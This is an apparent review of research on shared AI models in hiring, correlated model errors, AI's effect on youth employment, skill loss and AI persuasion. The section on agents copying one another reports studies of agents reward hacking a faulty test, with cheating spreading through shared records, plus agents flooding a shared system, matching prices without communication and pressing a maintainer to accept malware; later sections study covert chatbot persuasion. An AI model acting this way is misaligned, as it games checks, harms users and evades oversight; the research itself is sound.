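Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model scored highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, so their rejections may not have been mistakes.

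Later studies found similar overlap in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Frontier models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as two versions of Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier model and one with freely downloadable weights. Mixing strong and weaker models may therefore add more variety than switching between the leading companies, but with some loss of accuracy.

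Correlated errors quickly reduce the value of a second opinion. If the errors in *n* estimates have a correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range for human forecasters, 30 answers would be worth about 4.4.

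These pairwise figures can understate the risk that every model fails at once, leaving a person with no alternative. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on about 3 per cent of questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.5 per cent predicted from the correlation between pairs of models. Keeping only one model from each company did not close the gap.

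### Rivers of time

People who use AI to write and think may end up with the same ideas on tasks that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to a wide range of models and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then compared them. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is identical. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

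Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores look high mainly because the study compared them with scores for answers to unrelated prompts, which are about 0.11. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they will score much higher even if their ideas differ. For example, an answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief can easily score 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

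They also confirmed that models often compare time to a river, a metaphor that appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 new answers from 15 models. But people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team has a reliable sample of human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from AI, which is slight evidence for the original worry.

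Rewording the prompt helped somewhat. When the researchers asked for startling imagery or told models to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of classifiable answers to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Shared errors or just hard questions?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more basic problem with all such measurements. The criticism comes from within the field, since Garg worked on the study of 350 models and Raghavan on the original hiring model.

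On a test where half the questions are easy and half are hard, two models that have nothing in common might each answer 90 per cent of the easy questions and 30 per cent of the hard ones correctly. Each would be wrong on 40 per cent of the questions overall, and both would be wrong on 25 per cent, because they both struggle with the hard half. A simple baseline that ignores difficulty would put this overlap at only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, and an analyst who relied on it would mistake the difference for evidence of monoculture.

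Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models now agreed slightly less than expected.

That would settle the matter if anyone knew how hard the questions were. Analysts usually infer difficulty from how many models get a question wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues examined only OpenAI's models, they could no longer distinguish the correlation from noise, although these models probably share much of their design. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)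 uses a finer baseline that allows for tempting wrong answers to each question, but it also estimates them from other models.

The published correlations don't prove that models share a hidden defect, because some résumés may be hard for any model to assess. The cause hardly matters to an applicant whom every employer rejects, but it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. If the difficulty lies in the résumé, buying different models won't help. For policy, the most useful baseline would be whether the human evaluators whom the models replace would have rejected the same people.

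### Training models to fail differently

If models share blind spots because they learned from the same data, one remedy is to train each on separate data, but good data is expensive. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with only one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

Using several models can help when an error comes partly from the random choices made in training, because another run on the same data can produce a different model. A person rejected partly because of those choices has a real chance with each new model. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases, for a certain class of learning methods, the probability that every model fails the person shrinks exponentially with the number of models. A hiring vendor could in principle give each client a different model.

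Retraining cannot supply information that the data lacks. If the dataset contains nobody from a small group of qualified people, every retrained model may reject them all, and only more data would fix this. The results are purely mathematical and concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, so it is not yet known how well the idea works for large language models. Vendors would also need an incentive to retrain, since each client mostly cares about the accuracy of its own copy.

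### When agents copy one another

The models discussed so far made similar errors independently. Misconduct can also spread from one AI agent to another, because agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly read and build on each other's work. Vaid (2026) studied the spread of reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

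In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of agents that saw only honest work.

When an AI reviewer read the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated. One likely reason is that they could see from the record that the method worked, even if it was forbidden.

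Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating was 12 per cent instead of 30.

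These were all programming tasks, and Vaid planted the initial cheat in most of the experiments. The habit also didn't always last. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. The model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The large networks all ran a single OpenAI model, so they don't show whether adding a more resistant model would slow the spread.

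Agents built on one model also tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which can cause trouble even when none of them is copying another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name. That is harmless, but in another experiment, agents sharing a computer system all flooded it with requests to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents setting prices in a simulated market matched one another's prices to the penny, even after the researchers removed every direct means of communication.

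Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different instructions and come from different companies. But in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that bad behaviour may be correlated across copies of a model. He draws on real incidents, including one in which Anthropic agents jointly pressed a software maintainer to accept malware.

### The case for sharing

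Developers can spread the cost of a shared model over many users, so a small firm gets a better tool than it could build alone. Suppose the three employers in the earlier example replace their separate systems, each of which wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants, with a shared model that wrongly rejects 5 per cent. Among 10,000 qualified people who apply to all three, wrongful rejections fall from 6,000 to 1,500. But the number of people whom all three employers wrongly reject rises from 80 to 500, so reasonable people could prefer either arrangement. The shared model would need an error rate of 0.8 per cent or lower to avoid that increase.

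The simulations by Kim and colleagues also found benefits for some applicants. With 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs, those who found work got jobs nearer the top of their wish lists when all firms used one model, because the favoured candidates received many offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. However, the wish-list measure leaves out the applicants critics worry about, those who got no job.

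Among the simulated arrangements that relied on language models, firms made the worst hires when they used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each AI company, because the accuracy of those models mattered more than the similarity of their errors.

The number of vacancies also limits how much a variety of models can help. If there are 30 jobs and 60 applicants, 30 people will be disappointed whichever models the firms use. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* takes this into account when it sets out the moral objection to monoculture. People who are shut out everywhere have a strong complaint if an easy alternative would reduce such exclusion, but a much weaker one if it would only shut out somebody else instead. This reply to the objection works best for a single round of hiring. Over a working life, it is surely worse for the same people to lose every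 time than for different people to lose each time.

A single model is also easier to inspect and repair than a thousand separate ones. If researchers find that it marks down applicants with a certain disability, the vendor can correct it for every employer at once. But a bad update reaches every employer just as fast. Regulation may also reduce the number of models on offer. More importantly, someone has to notice a fault before the vendor can fix it. New York City already requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on what happens when several firms share one. Each employer sees only its own rejections. Finding the people whom every employer rejects requires records from many employers, and the vendor may be the only party that has them.

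## Is AI displacing workers?

Employers also use AI to do the work itself, which affects whether there is a job to apply for. American payroll records up to June 2026 show no widespread job losses, but they do show weaker hiring of young people in the occupations where AI can do the most. Economists disagree about how much of this decline in hiring is due to AI.

### From tasks to jobs

A job consists of many tasks, and AI usually takes over some of them before it can do the rest. A paralegal searches case law, drafts letters, reassures clients and files papers at court. If AI does the searching and drafting, the firm might give each paralegal more clients, or it might cut its paralegals from six to four. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, describes how AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates but can also make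 workers more productive, which may increase the demand for labour.

Whether AI displaces workers depends partly on prices and how customers respond to them. Suppose AI lets each of an agency's ten translators produce twice as much. If the agency halves its price and customers then order twice as many pages, it still needs all ten. If orders rise by only half, it needs seven or eight.

This only works if firms pass on their savings. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, firms expected AI to bring larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Any new demand would then have to come from elsewhere, such as better products or owners spending higher profits. Programming may be an early case of demand growing too slowly to protect jobs.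 France's statistics institute, INSEE (2026), reports that employment in the sector has turned down over the past two years while value added has been rising, in both France and the United States.

A firm can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 15 of its 100 clerks leave in a year and it replaces only five, it ends the year with 90. Ten people who would have been hired were not, and many of them will be young, since people starting out have no job to keep. Layoff counts don't include these missing hires. They can also exaggerate AI's role because, as DG Trésor notes, some companies blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

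### Why a capable model may not replace anyone

Suppose a clerk who costs $30 an hour spends 20 minutes on each insurance claim, so each claim costs $10. If a model drafts the decision for 50 cents and the clerk checks it in ten minutes, the cost falls to $5.50. If checking took 19 minutes, the firm would save nothing. In this example, making the model's work quicker to check matters much more than halving the price of running the model. That price matters more on long tasks, where an AI agent runs for hours.

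The firm also has to connect the model to its records, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. This helps explain why many firms that use AI have yet to benefit from it. Two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but only 31 per cent of those users reported in Genre and Parpais's survey that they had already seen productivity gains.

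Adoption varies by industry too, even though everyone can buy much the same models. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports Statistics Canada's finding that 35.9 per cent of Canadian workers used generative AI for work in the year before March 2026. The share was 65.6 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3 per cent in accommodation and food.

### Measuring exposure

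Few datasets record whether AI has changed a particular person's job. Economists therefore rank occupations by their exposure to AI and check whether employment has grown more slowly in the more exposed ones.

One common measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, uses GPT-4 to rate the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, an American database. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half if that would require additional software built around the model. The score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up, so an occupation can rank high even if nobody in it has used AI.

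The Anthropic Economic Index estimates what share of conversations with Claude concern each occupation's tasks, and whether people hand the task over (automation) or work through it with the model (augmentation). This usage data comes closer to showing whether AI replaces or assists workers, but it covers only one company's customers and does not identify their employers.

### The gap among young Americans

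*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applies both measures to records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations also rose, by about 4 per cent.

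Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations is about 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than job losses in the more exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

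The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this decline was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. Base pay hardly diverged, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, after controlling for augmentation and overall use, employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and a small positive one with employment of workers over 40. Young workers may be more exposed because AI is good at what textbooks and manuals teach, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and worse at what people learn on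 the job.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have isolated AI's effect. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in a working paper for the think tank EIG (2026), argue that AI is probably not behind the pattern. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and higher rates discourage hiring by making borrowing more expensive.

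The Stanford team tested several rival explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, controlling for other differences between them. The comparison uses firms that have been in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
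| How often job adverts offer remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Interest rates do not explain the gap well. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. This test is imperfect, though, because the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

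Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the history. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. A correction could account for the first 13 points of that fall, but the groups were back at roughly their old relative position by November 2022, and the other 17 points came afterwards. Excluding technology companies or computer occupations, where over-hiring was notorious, makes little difference.

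Education is much harder to rule out. Controlling for it halves the estimate, and in the sample that starts in 2021 it leaves only 6 points, which could be due to chance. School closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for unrelated reasons. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in formal education, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent of workers with a degree. Among occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so education is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

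Remote work is the most disputed alternative explanation. Firms may be less willing to hire beginners they would have to train remotely, and jobs that people can do from home are often ones AI can do. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts in four English-speaking countries. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that the effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to ADP payroll data, and the AI effect remained. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and coded seniority by role, while ADP's records include workers' ages.

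### The same pattern in France, a weaker one in Canada

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. The study ranks occupations by how easily generative AI could perform or assist with their tasks, and separately compares firms that report intensive AI use with other firms. It covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *L'IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) puts the drop in permanent hiring of young people at 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations.

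A drop in hiring does not necessarily reduce employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall in French hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. According to the headline of Rahmoune's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (2026), AI destroyed these contracts. But Bergeaud and colleagues found that contract terminations were also falling, so employers had fewer leavers to replace. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

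Statistics Canada was more sceptical in November 2026, and MoneySense reported its main conclusion in the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), sorted jobs by their exposure to AI and by how far AI would support the worker instead of doing the work (complementarity). Employment generally grew in all the groups between November 2022 and December 2025.

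Canada has had a broad slump in youth employment that AI can't easily explain. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the slump was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 per cent by mid-2026. Teenagers often work in shops and restaurants, and few restaurant workers use AI. TD Economics blames the economic cycle. It argues that companies that had held on to staff after the pandemic later cut back on hiring, and that employment and output weakened together both in industries exposed to AI and in those that weren't.

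The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while workers in both groups continued to leave or lose jobs at about the same rate. The gap in job-finding rates between the highest and lowest levels of exposure was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 points in 2015–2019, according to The Logic. The bank's researchers caution that this doesn't establish AI as the only cause. Their baseline ends three years before ChatGPT's release, so the change includes any effect of the pandemic.

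### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because Statistics Canada's conclusion is about the overall decline, while the Stanford gap is the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs. Suppose hiring of young people falls by 20 per cent in unexposed jobs and by 25 per cent in exposed ones. Something other than AI would explain most of the decline, but exposed jobs would still have done worse.

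The samples also differ. ADP's clients in the Stanford study are larger than average and have more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the latter was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. The decline in office work therefore looks real, but applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole country would probably overstate the problem. Some of the missing young workers may also have found jobs at small firms that the sample leaves out.

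A Banque de France (2026) note found that euro-area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This may be because AI helps them expand, or because expanding firms buy more AI. Total headcount can also hide changes in junior employment. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) studied data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, treating job adverts for staff to integrate AI as a sign that a firm had adopted it. According to AI World's summary of the results, junior hiring slowed sharply at the adopting firms while senior employment kept growing.

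### New models or wider use?

If displacement followed new models, young people's employment should drop after major releases, especially in the occupations where the new model had improved most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not test this. They report a gap that widened steadily, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Gradual adoption would produce this pattern, but so would frequent releases that each improved slightly on the last.

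Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum date the slowdown in junior hiring to the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The timing fits a response to the new product, but few companies could have reorganised their work around AI within months. They may instead have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or for unrelated reasons.

Differences between US states suggest that wider use of AI contributes to falling employment. The same models are available in every state, but employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the highest use of Claude per worker, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. This evidence is suggestive at best, because high-use states may share other problems. Differences between occupations point the same way, since the same model is associated with falling employment where people use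 it to automate work and stable employment where they use it to augment their work.

More capable models can displace workers from tasks that current models do badly, and cut the time workers spend checking the results. A limit on training might therefore slow later job losses, but not those caused by models already on the market.

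## How does heavy reliance on AI affect what a society knows?

Junior jobs also train people. A trainee who spends three years drafting contracts learns to recognise a bad one. If firms hire fewer beginners, fewer people will later be able to check what AI drafts. This is one route to epistemic erosion, a decline in a society's ability to produce, check and share reliable knowledge. People may also lose other skills they no longer practise. Newspapers and websites may lose readers and income once AI summarises their work. People who consult the same few systems may come to think and write alike, and the companies that run those systems may gain unusual power to persuade.

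### Learning with an assistant, then working without one

Researchers usually test for skill loss by letting some people use AI for a task, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants practised fractions or reading comprehension, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 already had the correct answers. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did three more questions alone. Each session took about 15 minutes.

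| Task | People analysed | Correct answers alone, after using AI | Correct answers alone, never had AI | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

Cohen's *d* expresses the gap as a fraction of the usual spread between people. The first result is probably too large because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants who had copied answers from GPT-5. They fixed this with a pretest in the second experiment, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

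Most of the AI group in the second experiment had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65 per cent right on the test afterwards. Those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so these groups may have differed in other ways. Everyone also took the test straight away, with no reward for a good score, so the results may partly reflect a temporary reluctance to try.

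*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several longer trials. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 high-school students GPT-4 for maths practice. Their practice scores rose by 48 per cent, but they scored 17 per cent lower than the control group on an exam without it. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz (*d* = 0.74) and didn't finish significantly faster. The sample was only 52 people, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026).

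Other results suggest that AI need not have this effect. Bastani and colleagues gave another group of students the same GPT-4 but instructed it to offer hints instead of solutions. These students' practice scores rose by 127 per cent, and they did not do detectably worse in the exam. In a trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI increased what people learned in one session by about a quarter (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026). A smaller gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas benefited most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

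Judging whether a claim is true is one of the most important skills for a society's knowledge. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people checked claims more accurately with AI's help. Over several weeks, however, they became less accurate on new items that they judged alone right after using it.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too, but the evidence is thin. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one direct study, from four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. Working without AI, 19 experienced doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect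 detection and that other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly.

Fan also cites 3.2 million recorded interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve. They did worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones, which looks like a mixture of lost learning and cheating. But Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support any claim about whole populations, in either direction. The trials measure skill in small groups, while AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but don't show what users can do alone.

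*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could weaken reasoning, writing and judgment together, and that they are less reliable than calculators. Losing a skill may not matter if the tool is dependable, and few people mind that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic. But people need reasoning, writing and judgment to notice when a language model is wrong.

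### A threshold that exists only in a model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that human skill could collapse suddenly once AI becomes good enough. Their mathematical model tracks human capability, *H*, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, *D*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time as follows:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

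The first part is learning, at a rate set by *α*. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn slowly when they have little skill to build on. The small number *ε* allows for relearning from almost nothing. The second part is forgetting, at a rate set by *β*, which increases with delegation. In a second equation, delegation grows faster the further AI's capability, *K*, exceeds people's own, and the more other people delegate.

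Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but settled at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. It fell most steeply near a *K* of 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. When *K* was 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but 0.305 is still less than a third of the maximum.

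These figures all come from the simulation, not from observations of people. Park and colleagues set separate forgetting rates for schoolwork, colonoscopy, navigation and flying, fitting each rate to a single result, which guaranteed a good fit. The schoolwork figure is the 17 per cent shortfall that Bastani and colleagues found when they compared students with and without AI. The students who used AI may have learned less to begin with, rather than forgotten what they knew. A further test against maths scores in 15 countries used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and its data ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

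In the model's equations alone, a fully skilled population stays skilled until AI matches it completely, at a *K* of 1. The earlier collapse appears only when the simulation adds random variation between people. Park and colleagues say that the threshold is a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. By their scoring of AI benchmarks, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, so such studies could begin now.

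The advice to keep practising doesn't depend on the threshold being right. American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots do more manual flying. People could also put the time they save into other skills. When Park and colleagues added a second skill to the model, total capability rose slightly, but only until AI became good at both.

### When readers stop at the summary

AI answers depend on reporting, reference works and forum posts that people produce. Many of the sites that publish this material rely on visitors for advertising revenue, subscriptions, donations or volunteer work. If readers get what they need from an AI summary, the site loses those visits but still bears the cost of the work.

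The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of those that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of the searches that showed one. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because Google shows them more often for searches phrased as questions, which may lead to fewer clicks even without a summary.

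Wikipedia and programmers' forums have lost activity too. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, and partly blamed AI answers. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get an answer faster, but nobody else can read, correct or learn from it.

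The summaries that replace these visits can be wrong. In an audit published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details, in 20 per cent. The broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But more accurate answers would give readers even less reason to visit the source, which could worsen the loss of income.

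### More creative stories that resemble one another

Different models often give similar answers, and people who use them can become more alike too. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who got story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers judged more creative but that resembled one another more. Each writer had a reason to use AI, even though the collection became less varied.

Ibrahim and colleagues worry that news articles, reports and policy drafts could also become more alike, narrowing the range of ideas in public debate. An experiment with short stories is weak evidence for that. Convergence can be good when people give up various false beliefs for the same true one. It becomes dangerous when the shared belief is wrong, because fewer people hold a different view that might lead them to question it.

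### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to push its users' opinions in a chosen direction. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used 18,978 text conversations to test how well AI persuades. AI moved people's views on British policy 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

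AI seems to win debates mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People could hardly tell its true claims from its false ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

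Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

These participants had agreed to have a conversation about politics or charity. The more common fear is that an assistant could change people's minds gradually while helping them with other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of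 covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

This is good evidence against the idea that unnoticed nudges quickly add up to a large change. A covert persuader has to wait for the subject to come up and presumably can't argue too hard, while an open one can make its whole case to someone who is listening. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users to sit through an argument. The advantage of open persuasion may also shrink with time. If the 21-point shift faded as quickly as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 3 points would remain after ten months.

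A shift of 1 point could still decide a close referendum if one company's assistant reached most voters and pushed them all the same way. The experiment also tested only one policy over eight weeks, on people who already had an opinion, and covert influence may be stronger when people have no firm view. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an eBook with a search engine or an AI assistant, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the assistant had a large effect. Labeling a message as AI-generated may not protect people much, although *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an intent to persuade weakens the effect.

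There is also little sign so far that AI is changing many minds outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuasion tool, its effects should be visible by now. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks it is difficult to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. Experiments avoid the attention problem by paying people to take part.

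### Correcting beliefs and sharing expertise

Persuasive AI can also make people better informed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative. But arguments against it produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the harm. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

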